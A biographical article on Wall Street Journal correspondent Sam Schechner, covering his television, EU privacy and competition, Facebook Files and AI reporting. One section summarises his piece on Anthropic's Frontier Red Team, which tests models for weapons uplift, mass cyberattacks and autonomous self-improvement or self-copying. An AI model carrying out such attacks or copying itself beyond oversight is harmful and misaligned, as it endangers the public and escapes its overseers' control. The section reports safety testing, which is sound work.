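# Sam Schechner, Wall Street Journal technology correspondent in Paris

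## Education, media reporting in New York and the move to Paris

Sam Schechner is an American journalist who writes about technology for The Wall Street Journal from Paris. He began at the newspaper as an entertainment columnist, then covered the business of television in New York, and moved to France sometime between the spring of 2012 and the start of 2014. Since then he has reported on European privacy and competition law, on artificial intelligence and, as part of larger teams, on Facebook and Elon Musk.

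In New York, Schechner's beat, the subject his editor assigned him to cover continuously, was television. The bylines of the stories from that time discussed here all name at least one other person, and they don't show who did which part of the reporting. The Journal's 2025 Pulitzer Prize for national reporting, for a series about Musk, was a staff prize, given to the newsroom as a whole rather than to named reporters. Schechner claimed only "a small role" on the team in a post on the social network Bluesky.

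### Education and first job at the Journal

Schechner comes from New York City and graduated from Brown University, according to a staff memo by Jonathan Krim, then the Journal's technology editor. Talking Biz News, a trade site for business journalists, reprinted the memo in full under the title *WSJ names new tech reporters, Europe tech editor*. Krim wrote that Schechner joined the paper as an entertainment columnist for Personal Journal, its consumer section, then moved to the media and marketing bureau in New York, where he covered the television business. He was on that beat by October 2009, when his byline appeared on a long story about the sale of NBC. His field of study, graduation year, earlier jobs and start date at the Journal are unknown.

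Krim also listed what he thought were the highlights: news of Amazon's and Intel's moves into online video, Comcast's purchase of NBC Universal, Oprah Winfrey's new cable network, and "the seamy world of arm wrestling". He was not a neutral judge, since he was announcing a promotion. But most of the business stories on his list can be traced through dated articles, which show what Schechner and his colleagues reported and, in a few cases, whether it came true.

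### The television beat

American television companies at the time made their money partly from advertising and partly from fees paid by cable, satellite and phone companies, which sold households a bundle of channels and passed on part of the monthly price. Those fees came to more than $30 billion a year. Internet video put them at risk because households that could watch their shows online might stop paying for the bundle. Most of Schechner's larger stories from these years are about attempts to profit from that change or hold it off.

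Comcast, the country's largest cable company, wanted control of NBC Universal, whose programming it distributed. General Electric owned NBC Universal with a French minority partner. In October 2009, Schechner, Ovide and McCracken (2009) described the terms under discussion in *Comcast, NBC Deal Still Faces Obstacles*. Comcast would contribute cash and its own cable networks in return for 51% of the enlarged company. NBC Universal would borrow money and pass it to GE along with Comcast's cash, leaving the debt with a business that Comcast now controlled. The talks were at an early stage, with financial and legal questions unresolved, and people familiar with them gave the deal even odds.

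Two months later, Schechner, McCracken and Colchester (2009) reported in *Comcast, GE Ready to Announce Deal* that the companies would announce the deal that Thursday, after nine months of work, and that Vivendi, a telecom and media group in Paris, had agreed over the weekend to sell its 20% of NBC Universal. The companies announced the deal that Thursday, and PBS NewsHour's *Comcast's NBC Deal Reshapes TV Landscape With 'Fat Pipes'* (2009) put the offer at $13.75 billion for 51%, the same share as in the October story.

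Comcast already owned the wires that carried television and broadband into people's homes. With NBC Universal, it would also own a broadcast network, a string of cable channels and a film studio. This worried the rest of the industry, presumably because rival channels would depend on Comcast to carry them and rival cable companies would have to buy NBC's programmes from it.

Krim credits Schechner with breaking the news of Amazon's plans for a video subscription service. The Journal published the story in August 2010. According to The Independent's account of it, *Amazon trying to launch TV, movie subscriber service*, Amazon had proposed to several media companies, including NBC Universal, Time Warner and Viacom, a subscription with unlimited films and television shows. Amazon hoped to start in time for the holiday season, but it was unclear whether any of the companies would take part.

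Netflix was the reason for the hurry. In December, Wingfield and Schechner (2010) explained in *No Longer Tiny, Netflix Gets Respect—and Creates Fear* why Hollywood now feared a company that had started by mailing DVDs to people. Netflix had 16.9 million subscribers at the end of September 2010, up 52% in a year. Over two quarters, the number of American households paying for television had fallen for the first time since cable began. Studios feared that Netflix would come to dominate online film and television the way Apple's iTunes Store dominated music, and that anyone who wanted an audience would then have to accept its terms.

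The article reported that pay television had lost about 335,000 households out of roughly 100 million, or a third of one percent. Netflix had gained nearly six million subscribers over the year, so most of them had presumably kept their cable or never had it. Wingfield and Schechner also reported that Time Warner expected its HBO channel to lose 1.5 million subscribers in 2010, which the company blamed on the weak economy and changes in its promotions, not on people swapping cable for the web. The worry about cable rested more on Netflix's price, with plans starting at $7.99 a month, and on what might happen later than on losses so far.

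The article also explains well why the studios kept selling to a company they feared. Netflix had agreed to pay about $1 billion over five years for films from Epix, a pay channel owned by three studios. That was welcome money, but at about $200 million a year it was far less than the $30 billion from traditional distributors. So the studios were careful about what they sold. Warner Bros. let Netflix have shows it had struggled to sell for reruns on ordinary television and held back big earners such as *Two and a Half Men*. Starz, another pay channel, had a streaming deal with Netflix that was due to expire in 2011, and its executives thought Netflix might one day buy directly from the studios and cut Starz out. Other executives hoped that several technology companies would bid against each other and push prices up.

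Wingfield and Schechner also reported that Amazon would bundle the video with Prime, its $79-a-year shipping membership. Amazon did so in February 2011, giving American Prime members 5,000 films and shows at no extra cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon launches Netflix-like streaming service with content from Warner Bros., Sony* (2011). The launch, planned for the holidays, came a couple of months late. Two major studios, Sony and Time Warner's Warner Bros., had agreed to provide older films.

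NBC Universal, News Corp. and Disney owned Hulu, which had offered their shows free since 2008. The Benton Institute's *Hulu Reworks Its Script as Digital Change Hits TV*, a summary of a Journal story from January 2011, described Hulu as one of the top earners of advertising money in web video. But the owners worried that free shows online were hurting their older business, and they disagreed with one another and with Hulu's managers about how much to give away.

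TVWeek's *Today's Must-Read Report* (2011) recommended Schechner and Jessica E. Vascellaro's story on Hulu to its trade readers. They reported that Disney and News Corp. were considering pulling some free programmes from Hulu while selling more to Netflix, Microsoft and Apple. Hulu's managers had discussed turning the site into an online cable operator, which would offer subscribers live channels and on-demand shows over the web in bundles much like those of cable companies. Bruce Rosenblum, who ran television at Warner Bros., told the reporters that Hulu's business model remained unclear and that the whole industry's model would break down if enough people gave up cable.

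The owners settled on something milder for the time being. By May, Vascellaro and Schechner (2011) reported in *Hulu Near Deal to Keep Shows Coming* that Hulu was close to a multiyear renewal. It would keep exclusive rights to show current episodes free at the same time as the networks' own websites, but some shows might reach the free service later than before, and the owners could more easily sell their programmes elsewhere.

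The second scoop that Krim credits to Schechner came in March 2012 and revealed that the chipmaker Intel was planning a television service under its own name. Intel wanted to be a "virtual cable operator", selling a bundle of channels over customers' existing internet connections without owning any cable. Engadget's *Intel plans branded IPTV service, could launch by end of 2012* (2012), summarizing the Journal's report, noted that chief executive Paul Otellini personally backed the project and that Intel had shown media companies its own set-top box. No TV programmer had signed on, although Intel hoped to launch by the end of the year.

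Next TV's *Intel* reports that one consultant, Shahid Khan, said the business model did not work if the aim was to replace cable. His objection has some force, because a newcomer had to get its channels from the same media companies that cable did, and those companies had no obvious reason to help it undercut their best customers. A source at Intel later confirmed the broad outline of the plan to the trade press, according to Next TV's *Intel's Virtual Cable Service Won't Blow Up the TV Bundle*, but the service was not ready to show at the Las Vegas electronics fair in January 2013. As with Amazon, the reporting was right about the plan but wrong about the date. This is a normal risk when sources are still negotiating, because they know what they want but can only hope for a date.

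### Paris

The evidence fits a move to Paris in 2012 or 2013, but any narrower date would be a guess. Schechner's name is on the Hulu story of May 2011. Krim also credits him with the Intel scoop of March 2012, which suggests he was covering the American television business then, though Krim did not mention where he was working at the time. Roush (2014), in *Wall Street Journal appoints Israeli to head up European-Mideastern-African tech coverage*, dates Krim's memo to 16 January 2014. By then Schechner was in Paris and had, Krim wrote, "already done a terrific job" covering technology, telecoms and other staples of French corporate life, which suggests he had been there for more than a few weeks.

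So Schechner's first work in France was corporate reporting, with technology as one subject among several. Then, in the memo, Krim made him senior technology reporter for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, with a mandate to cover the industry across the region. Krim also appointed Amir Mizroch as technology editor for the region and Lisa Fleisher as a second reporter, both in London. The Journal was expanding its technology coverage abroad at the time, and Adweek's *Wall Street Journal Expands Global Tech Team* listed Mizroch and Fleisher among the additions to WSJD, the paper's technology section.

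Schechner's new beat overlapped with his old one. By the end of 2010 his television stories often featured technology companies, and the December article included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Netflix alongside the studios and cable operators they were bargaining with. He also had some exposure to telecoms through the sale of NBC Universal, which involved Vivendi. Most of those stories raised the question of who controls the route between producers and viewers, which applies equally to app stores and search engines.

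He was still in Paris in 2025. That May, he told host Brian Lehrer in the New York radio segment *Overcoming Tech-Induced Laziness* (WNYC) that he spoke fluent French "even after all these years" but still found it a pain sometimes. He had started using ChatGPT for some of his French writing, and his essay about the results also led to an appearance on New Zealand radio, in RNZ's *Realizing AI can make us dumber. So what now?* (2025).

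## European regulation and team investigations

Most of the companies on Schechner's new beat were based in the United States. A business paper still has enough reason to keep a reporter in Paris, because these companies also have millions of users in the European Union, and an EU ruling can change how they make money.

Three EU laws matter most here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs how organisations collect and use personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that puts extra duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from illegal and harmful content. (The AI Act, which covers artificial intelligence, came later.)

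On 3 December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, reached a preliminary finding that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had broken the Digital Services Act (DSA) by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. If the finding stands, the fine could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Because the ceiling is based on worldwide turnover rather than European sales, a European case can matter a great deal to American shareholders.

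Companies also go to court over whether a law applies to them. The Commission named Meta a gatekeeper in September 2023. In June 2026, the EU's General Court annulled that decision for Marketplace, Facebook's buying-and-selling service, but upheld it for Messenger, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026).

### The apps that sent data to Facebook

Schechner and Secada (February 2019) reported in *You Give Apps Sensitive Personal Information. Then They Tell Facebook* that popular phone apps were sending Facebook intimate details about their users, often within seconds. Many apps were already widely known to notify Facebook when someone opened them. The new finding was that some also sent what people typed in or measured, even if those people had no Facebook account.

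The Journal tested more than 70 of the most popular apps in Apple's store, all in categories that handle sensitive information. Testers used each app while software recorded its internet traffic, including what went to Facebook and other outside companies. At least 11 of the apps sent Facebook potentially sensitive information. Those 11 had tens of millions of downloads in total.

The reporters chose apps that were likely to handle sensitive data, so their sample doesn't show how common the practice was among apps in general. Within the sample, the practice varied by type of app. At least six of the top 15 health and fitness apps sent such information right after collecting it, while none of the top ten finance apps appeared to send any.

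Instant Heart Rate, the most popular heart-rate app on Apple's phones, sent Facebook a user's pulse as soon as it had recorded it. Flo, a period tracker that claimed 25 million active users, notified Facebook when a woman was having her period or had said that she wanted to get pregnant. Realtor.com sent the location and price of the homes a user looked at and indicated which ones were favourites. The article disclosed that Realtor.com belongs to a subsidiary of News Corp, the Journal's parent company. None of the three apps offered any apparent way to stop the sharing. In a radio interview that week, WKNO's *Apps Give Private Data To Facebook Without User's Knowledge or Permission* (2019), Schechner also listed blood pressure among the data sent.

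The data travelled through Facebook's software development kit (SDK), a package of code that developers build into their apps. Thousands of apps contained it. The SDK included an analytics service called App Events, which recorded standard actions, such as completing a purchase, so that developers could study their users and aim Facebook advertisements at them. Developers could also define "custom app events", and apps sent the sensitive information through these. The main point of dispute became who was to blame, since developers decided what to record, while Facebook supplied the channel and received the data.

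Flo first replied that it did not send "critical user data" and that the data it did send was "depersonalized". The tests contradicted this, showing that Flo sent the information with a unique advertising identifier, which can be matched to a device or a profile. Flo's privacy policy had also promised not to send outside companies information about cycles, pregnancy or symptoms that users had not chosen to share. After the Journal pointed out the identifier, Flo promised to "substantially limit" its use of outside analytics while it carried out a privacy audit.

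Facebook conceded that some of the sharing appeared to break its terms, which barred developers from sending health, financial or other sensitive information. A spokeswoman said the company was telling the apps to stop and looking for ways to keep such data off its systems. She also said that Facebook did not use custom events to personalise advertisements or content, although its terms allowed it to.

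The Journal couldn't check that last claim, because software that monitors traffic leaving a phone can't detect what happens on Facebook's servers. The reporters found a 2015 patent application describing how app data might help Facebook target advertisements, but a patent application shows only what a company has thought of doing. The evidence of what the apps sent was much stronger. The Journal paid Disconnect, a maker of privacy software, to retest some of the apps, and the results were the same. The Journal's own tools couldn't read traffic from Android phones, but Esther Onfroy, a security researcher, ran a separate test and found that the Android version of BetterMe, a weight-loss app, was also sending users' weights and heights to Facebook.

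Some apps stopped sharing the data after the story appeared, and Facebook reminded large advertisers and developers of its rules, according to KFF Health News' *Apps Have Been Sharing Sensitive Health Data With Facebook*. Flo stopped sharing in early 2019 and settled with the U.S. Federal Trade Commission in 2021. The settlement required Flo to tell its customers what it had done and get their permission before sharing health information again, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*.

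The lawsuits took much longer. Flo's users sued Flo, Facebook, Google and the analytics company Flurry in a combined case. Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, describes the case in *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*. The nationwide class covers women who entered period or pregnancy information into the app between November 2016 and 28 February 2019, six days after the Journal published its story. Google and Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it, on 31 July 2025.

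Meta, the only remaining defendant, argued that there was no proof it had "intentionally" obtained the data, and it pointed to its terms, much as its spokeswoman had in 2019. On 1 August the jury found that Meta had broken California privacy law by using the SDK to record women's answers about their last period and whether they wanted to get pregnant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Illegally Recorded Women’s Menstrual Data, Jury Finds* (2025), which called the decision the first major privacy verdict against a big technology company. The case involved the same app, SDK and kind of data that Schechner and Secada had described six years earlier, though the jurors ruled on the evidence at trial, not on the Journal's article.

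Judge James Donato refused to overturn the verdict that September (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Overturn Menstrual-Data Wiretapping Verdict*, 2025). The users' lawyers then asked for $5,000 for each member of the California class, the amount they say state law requires (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case*, 2025). Meta was preparing an appeal (Grande, *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions*, 2025). MLex's *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* puts the potential bill at $6 billion, which at $5,000 each would mean about 1.2 million women.

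The other defendants settled for far less, a total of $59.5 million. On 29 October 2026 Donato said he would give the settlements final approval but trimmed the lawyers' request for $19 million in fees, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

### Meta's advertising model in Europe

The 2019 article also mentioned that Germany's competition authority had just ordered Facebook to stop using data from other apps and websites without permission. Facebook appealed, and the dispute reached the EU's top court, which ruled in July 2023. By then, Facebook's parent had renamed itself Meta and was under pressure from privacy regulators over how it targeted advertisements.

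Meta wanted to keep using people's activity on Facebook and Instagram to choose which advertisements to show them. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data this way, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission had ordered Meta to fix the one it relied on. The story that followed was on Schechner's beat, and the Journal covered it early.

In March 2023 the Journal reported that Meta would let Europeans opt out of some highly personalized ads. Those who did would see ads based only on broad categories such as age range and general location, not on the videos they watched or the posts they clicked on, according to GigaLaw's summary, *Meta to Let European Users Opt Out of Some Highly Personalized Ads*. Users would have to fill in an online form, and Meta would review each request before granting it. Targeting would stay on for anyone who didn't find or finish the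 form, which is presumably most people. The privacy group noyb, whose complaint had led to the Irish order, planned a legal challenge, according to IAPP's *Meta plans EU targeted advertising opt-outs* (2023).

Then the top court ruled that Meta had to get consent first. In August Meta said it intended to do so, and The Record credited the Journal with breaking the news. The offer covered users in the EU and a few neighbouring countries, but not Americans. It was a much bigger concession than the form, because users who did nothing would no longer count as having agreed.

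By October, Meta was proposing to charge Europeans about $14 a month for Facebook or Instagram without advertisements, according to *Meta proposes charging Europeans $14 a month to avoid ads* (Morris, 2023). Meta launched the paid version in November at €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone, roughly €120 or €156 a year. Anyone who wanted to keep using the services for free had to accept tracking.

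Meta maintained that the subscription followed the court's direction. In July 2024, however, the Commission reached a preliminary view that "pay or consent" broke a different law, the DMA, because users could not freely consent to Meta combining their data across its services, according to Fortune (2024). The DMA requires that people who refuse still get an equivalent but less personalised service. An ad-free subscription doesn't meet that test because it is a different product that costs money.

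In November 2024 Meta cut the subscription price and added a free option with less personalised advertisements (Chan, 2024, *Worried about creepy ads on Instagram and Facebook*). The European consumers' organisation BEUC (2026) objected that Meta showed the new option late in the sequence of screens and described it in unclear and slanted language.

The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for the version of its "pay or consent" model introduced in November 2023, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). In June the Commission warned of daily fines after Meta said it would make only limited further changes, RTÉ reported. Meta challenged the fine in the General Court in July (Crofts, *Meta goes to EU court to challenge 'pay or consent' fine*, 2025) but kept negotiating. In December it agreed to let users choose, from January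 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalisation.

The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) described this as the first time Meta's social networks had offered such a choice. The Commission evidently did not count the November 2024 option. BEUC criticised the 2026 version too, so the argument over wording and screen design continues.

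After nearly three years, Meta had returned to something close to its March 2023 plan, which offered users ads based on less personal data at no charge. The big difference is that Meta now has to present the choice to users, who in 2023 would have had to find a form and wait for Meta's approval. That seems to me a real gain for users, though its size depends on how many choose the ads that use less data. The Commission said it would seek evidence on that once the new model was running.

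The €200 million fine was much smaller than the €1.2 billion fine Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in May 2023 under the GDPR for sending European users' data to the United States. But the advertising cases concerned how Meta makes its money.

### The Facebook Files

The app investigation had relied on testing from outside the company. For the Facebook Files, a series that began in September 2021, the Journal obtained a large collection of Facebook's internal documents, so its reporters could compare the company's public statements with what Facebook's researchers told managers.

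Gizmodo Australia summed up the first week. Facebook had a secret system that exempted certain users from its rules. Its own research had found that Instagram harmed young girls, and algorithm changes meant to reduce toxic content had backfired. Executives had also been slow to respond to reports of organised crime on the platform.

Schechner shared the byline on the article that closed that week with Jeff Horwitz and Emily Glazer, according to Ethics at Work's *How Facebook Hobbled Mark Zuckerberg’s Bid to Get America Vaccinated*. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had announced that the company would use its resources to push 50 million people toward Covid-19 vaccines. For more than a month, Facebook researchers had been warning that hostile comments were swamping vaccine posts, often factual ones that Facebook wanted people to see, according to an extract in the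 Genetic Literacy Project's *How Mark Zuckerberg’s plans to ‘get America vaccinated’ were undermined by… Facebook* (2021).

Promoting good information could not solve this problem and might even make it worse, because if Facebook showed a health agency's post to more people, it also showed them the comments underneath. According to passages that Low (2021) reposted on his blog, two-thirds of the comments in a random sample of English-language comments mentioning Covid-19 and vaccines were against vaccination, far above the level of opposition among Americans generally.

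That figure counts comments, not people, and the article also described "big whales", accounts that posted in bulk. A small number of very active users can make a comment section look much more hostile than the public is. This may not have mattered much for Zuckerberg's campaign, since someone unsure about the vaccine would have read the same comments either way. Schechner discussed the findings the following Monday on a Journal podcast, Audioboom's *How Facebook Users Undermined Zuckerberg's Covid Vaccine Goals* (2021).

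The Journal also reviewed internal documents that year about how many people actually used Facebook. The company had examined about 5,000 recent sign-ups and concluded that existing users had opened at least 32% of them, and perhaps as many as 56%. According to a May memo, the number of American users in their twenties often exceeded the number of Americans that age. Duplicate accounts matter to advertisers, even if nobody meant any harm, because advertisers pay to reach people.

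The series won the 2022 Gerald Loeb Award for beat reporting (Roush, 2022), one of the main prizes in American business journalism. The official list of winners in PR Newswire's *Lifetime Achievement Award presented to Michelle Singletary of The Washington Post* (2022) names eight reporters: Horwitz, Georgia Wells, Deepa Seetharaman, Keach Hagey, Justin Scheck, Newley Purnell, Schechner and Glazer. Horwitz led the team.

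Purnell's blog post *We Won a Loeb Award for our Facebook Files Series* (2022) also lists a George Polk Award, an award from the Deadline Club in New York and one from SABEW, the American association of business journalists. Horwitz and the Journal's staff won the New York Press Club's highest honour, the Gold Keyboard, according to Talking Biz News' *WSJ’s Horwitz and staff wins NY Press Club’s highest award* (2022). The Online Journalism Awards (2022) list the accompanying podcasts in the category for ongoing audio series.

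The Scripps Howard awards also honoured the series under the Ursula and Gilbert Farfel Prize for national and international investigative reporting, again in the names of Horwitz and staff. Scripps' *The Facebook Files* (2022) credits it with leading to congressional hearings, a bipartisan investigation, legislation and a rebuke from Facebook's oversight board. Prize organisers have an incentive to overstate the impact of work they honour, and "legislation" may refer to bills that did not become law.

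### Musk Above the Law

Schechner's role in the Journal's next big prize, for the 2024 series "Musk Above the Law", is harder to determine. The series was about Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who became a major force in American politics that year. The description Schechner shared on Bluesky lists Musk's drug use, his secret conversations with Russian president Vladimir Putin, and his close ties to Tesla's board.

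The Putin story, from October 2024, raised the most obvious national security questions. SpaceX launches satellites for the American government, so private contact between its chief executive and the leader of a hostile state would be news whatever they discussed. The articles on Tesla's board covered a more familiar business subject, whether directors with close personal ties to a chief executive can supervise him properly.

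The series won the Pulitzer Prize for national reporting on 5 May 2025 (Roush, 2025, *WSJ wins Pulitzer for Musk coverage*). The Pulitzer citation mentions Musk's turn to conservative politics, his use of legal and illegal drugs and his conversations with Putin, but not the Tesla board. The prize went to the staff, so there is no list of individual winners, as there was for the Loeb, to show who worked on the series.

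The team was spread out enough that one member, Aruna Viswanatha, did not know the Journal had entered the series until an editor summoned her to New York for the announcement. She told the story in Rutgers University's *Alumna Part of Pulitzer Prize-Winning Team for Wall Street Journal Series*. Schechner claimed a "small role," but his exact contribution is unknown, and neither the citation nor his post connects him with a particular article. The conversations with Putin seem the part of the series most likely to have needed a reporter in Europe, but that is a guess based on geography.

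## Artificial intelligence enters the beat

At the start of 2023, artificial intelligence was one of many subjects Schechner covered, and Meta's dispute with European privacy regulators was still the bigger ongoing story. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT only a few weeks earlier.

In January he reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that Microsoft planned to build OpenAI's tools into all its products. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had announced this on a panel hosted by the Journal. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, but under the new plan, people who used Word or Excel at work would come across the technology without looking for it. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February, and in November it began selling large companies an AI assistant for its Office programs at $30 per user a month.

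### Copyright and the AI Act

His next big AI story was about the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses, so software that ranks job applicants is regulated more tightly than a spam filter. Chatbots are hard to classify this way because their makers can't know what people will use them for, so members of the European Parliament drafted extra rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other material. In April 2023 Schechner reported that the draft would make developers disclose the copyrighted material they had used to train their systems.

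Publishers and authors had an interest in this because they can't demand payment from a developer without knowing that it copied their work. But a full list would be very hard to produce. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes or draws something, so nearly everything a developer collects from the web belongs to somebody, and no register covers it all.

The rule survived in a weaker form in the final law, which came into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training material, whether or not it is copyrighted. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets copyright owners refuse to have their work mined for data. In July 2025 the Commission issued a template for the summary, in which developers are to list their large public datasets and, for material they collected from the web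 themselves, the top 10% of domains by volume.

A newspaper may be able to learn from such a summary that a developer copied its website, but a novelist will usually not learn whether a particular book was in the training data. Authors' and publishers' organisations complained that the rules fell short. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The law gave the Commission power, from August 2026, to fine developers who break these rules.

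### Mistral's cheaper models

In late 2023 the French government, along with Germany and Italy, tried to soften the AI Act's proposed rules for the most general AI models, arguing that they would hold back European companies. France most wanted to protect Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that Schechner profiled in February 2024.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, was 31 and had worked at a Google unit in Paris until the previous year. He founded the company with two friends from engineering school. It was nine months old, had raised more than $500 million and was worth slightly more than $2 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The 9-Month-Old AI Startup Challenging Silicon Valley’s Giants*. Mensch didn't think that good AI required enormous scale, or that American companies would necessarily dominate.

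Language models had improved fairly predictably as developers trained them on more data with more computing power, which favoured companies that could spend billions. But Mensch told the Journal that he wanted Mistral to be "the most capital-efficient company" in AI. Axios' *How Mistral became French for AI* (2024) reported the remark that week. Mensch said Mistral's new flagship model had cost less than €20 million to train. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the cost of his company's largest model at more than $100 million.

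That comparison is weaker than it looks. Both figures came from chief executives with something to sell. Mistral's model was not as good as OpenAI's best, and it came out almost a year later, when the same performance cost less to reach. Mistral had also raised half a billion dollars, which was a small sum only by the standards of its rivals.

Mistral also announced a partnership with Microsoft the day the profile appeared. Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers and take a small stake in the company. The deal made commercial sense because Mistral needed customers and Microsoft had them. But some members of the European Parliament were angry that a company France had defended as a European champion had gone into business with OpenAI's main backer. Axios noted that some of Mistral's models were open, meaning anyone could download and run them, but the new flagship was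 not.

In *What is Mistral AI?* (July 2026), Staley described Mistral as Europe's leading AI start-up, and *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* (2026) gives its value in the title. The company's sales pitch has changed somewhat. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Mensch told a small audience that the rest of the world should control its own AI future instead of leaving it to Silicon Valley. Most people at the summit preferred to hear Altman or Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

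### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Schechner's longest article on AI safety testing, published in December 2024, was about Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The company's Frontier Red Team had 11 people, led by Logan Graham, and tested whether each new model could help cause a catastrophe. A red team tries to make a system do harm so that the weakness can be fixed before others find it.

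The article opens in a San Francisco conference room, where Newton Cheng, who ran the team's cybersecurity tests, started a thousand copies of an AI program and told each to break into a test computer or website. This was one of thousands of tests the team ran that October on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The team tested for three main dangers. The first was that a model might help someone without much training build a biological or chemical weapon. The second was that it might carry out cyberattacks, perhaps in very large numbers at once. The third was that it might work well for long stretches without human help on tasks such as writing software and AI research, which might let it improve or copy itself.

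The results mattered because, under Anthropic's written policy, a model that reaches a set threshold for dangerous abilities needs stronger protections before release. For weapons, the threshold was roughly whether the model would significantly help someone with a basic technical education. The October model was more capable than its predecessor but stayed below the thresholds, so Anthropic released it under its existing protections.

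If a model fails this kind of test, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may not have found the right instructions or given it the right tools. A dangerous result is therefore easier to interpret than a reassuring one. But test targets are simpler than the systems that real attackers face, so the tests can also overstate the danger.

Schechner's main question was whether companies should be testing their own models. No American law required them to test for such dangers, or to hold back a model that did badly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran similar tests and had made similar promises. But some safety advocates doubted that companies racing one another could police themselves, since the people who set the threshold also lose money if a model crosses it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested the new Claude before its release, but Anthropic had agreed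 to this voluntarily.

Other researchers thought the danger was far-fetched. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had told the Journal two months earlier that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." On that view, the tests are mostly a distraction, and it doesn't matter much who runs them. But LeCun's argument was mainly about machines that outsmart and overpower people. It is less convincing against the risk of a person using a chatbot to plan an attack, because that could happen even if the chatbot had no goals of its own.

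Two months after the article, a controlled trial suggested that the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help terrorists make biological weapons, according to Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which retells a TIME investigation. Five members of the team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when the results came in. They went back to their hotel room, turned a bed on its side to use as a desk and studied the data for hours without reaching a clear answer. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

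Supporters of self-testing can point to the ten-day delay as a real sacrifice in a very competitive market. Sceptics can reply that Anthropic alone decided how long to wait and how much doubt was acceptable. Both points seem right to me, but the second is more serious, because a less careful company could have seen the same results and released the model on time.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to talk about this work. Its red team belongs to the policy division, under co-founder Jack Clark, while its other safety and security teams report to technical managers, according to Fortune's *Anthropic red team pushes AI models into the danger zone* (2025). Unlike similar groups elsewhere, the red team has explicit orders to publicise its findings. Warnings about dangerous models can inform governments and make Anthropic look like the responsible choice. Letting a reporter watch a test presumably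 served both purposes, though the commercial motive doesn't make what he saw less useful.

### Nuclear power for AI

In February 2025, Schechner reported exclusively that French President Emmanuel Macron wanted to dedicate a gigawatt of nuclear power to one of the world's largest AI computing sites. Training large models takes a lot of electricity, and by then power supply had become one of the main limits on new data centres, but France had more power than it needed.

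A gigawatt is about the output of one large reactor. France has 57 reactors and exported an average of around ten gigawatts of electricity in 2024, so the plan would use roughly a tenth of those exports. Generating most of that power emits very little carbon dioxide, which matters to technology companies with climate targets.

The story appeared as Macron opened an AI summit in Paris, where he announced $113 billion of investment. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. insideHPC's *‘Plug, Baby, Plug’* (2025) takes its title from Macron's answer to Donald Trump's oil slogan, "drill, baby, drill".

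Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in Britain, was to build the site. It planned to start construction in the third quarter of 2025 and connect 250 megawatts to AI chips by late 2026, according to MNI's *France Pledges 1GW Nuclear Power to AI Project*, which drew on the Journal's report. The first stage would hold about 120,000 Nvidia chips, rising to 500,000 by 2028. The figures are consistent, since both stages work out at about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Fluidstack also talked of reaching ten gigawatts by 2030, which would use all of France's 2024 electricity export surplus.

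The financing was less settled. Fluidstack announced an initial investment of €10 billion, which World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* linked to a first phase that would eventually hold 500,000 chips. That comes to €20,000 per chip, which was less than the price of Nvidia's best chips at the time and left nothing for buildings or power lines. The €10 billion could therefore only be a start, and the Journal estimated the project's total cost at tens of billions of dollars. According to MNI, Fluidstack still had to secure its financing and chips, and it hoped to borrow part of the money against the chips.

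Fluidstack and two French ministers signed a memorandum of understanding at the summit, which normally records an intention and doesn't oblige anyone to build. The deadline for the first 250 megawatts has arrived, and it's unclear whether any of the planned chips are running. In November 2025, Fluidstack took on a much larger project in the United States, as Anthropic's partner in a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas and New York.

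### American technology in Europe

Even if Fluidstack builds the French site, its chips will come from an American company. Mistral's models depend on Nvidia too. European plans for technological independence usually have this difficulty because they tend to replace one layer of a system while the layers underneath stay American.

In early 2026 the French government began with software that was easier to replace, ordering its employees to switch from American video-calling programs such as Teams and Zoom to one developed by the French state. That February, in a Journal podcast episode about the order, *Do Foreign Governments Need American Tech?*, host Luke Vargas interviewed David Amiel, the minister leading the policy, and asked Schechner what the wider movement could mean for Silicon Valley.

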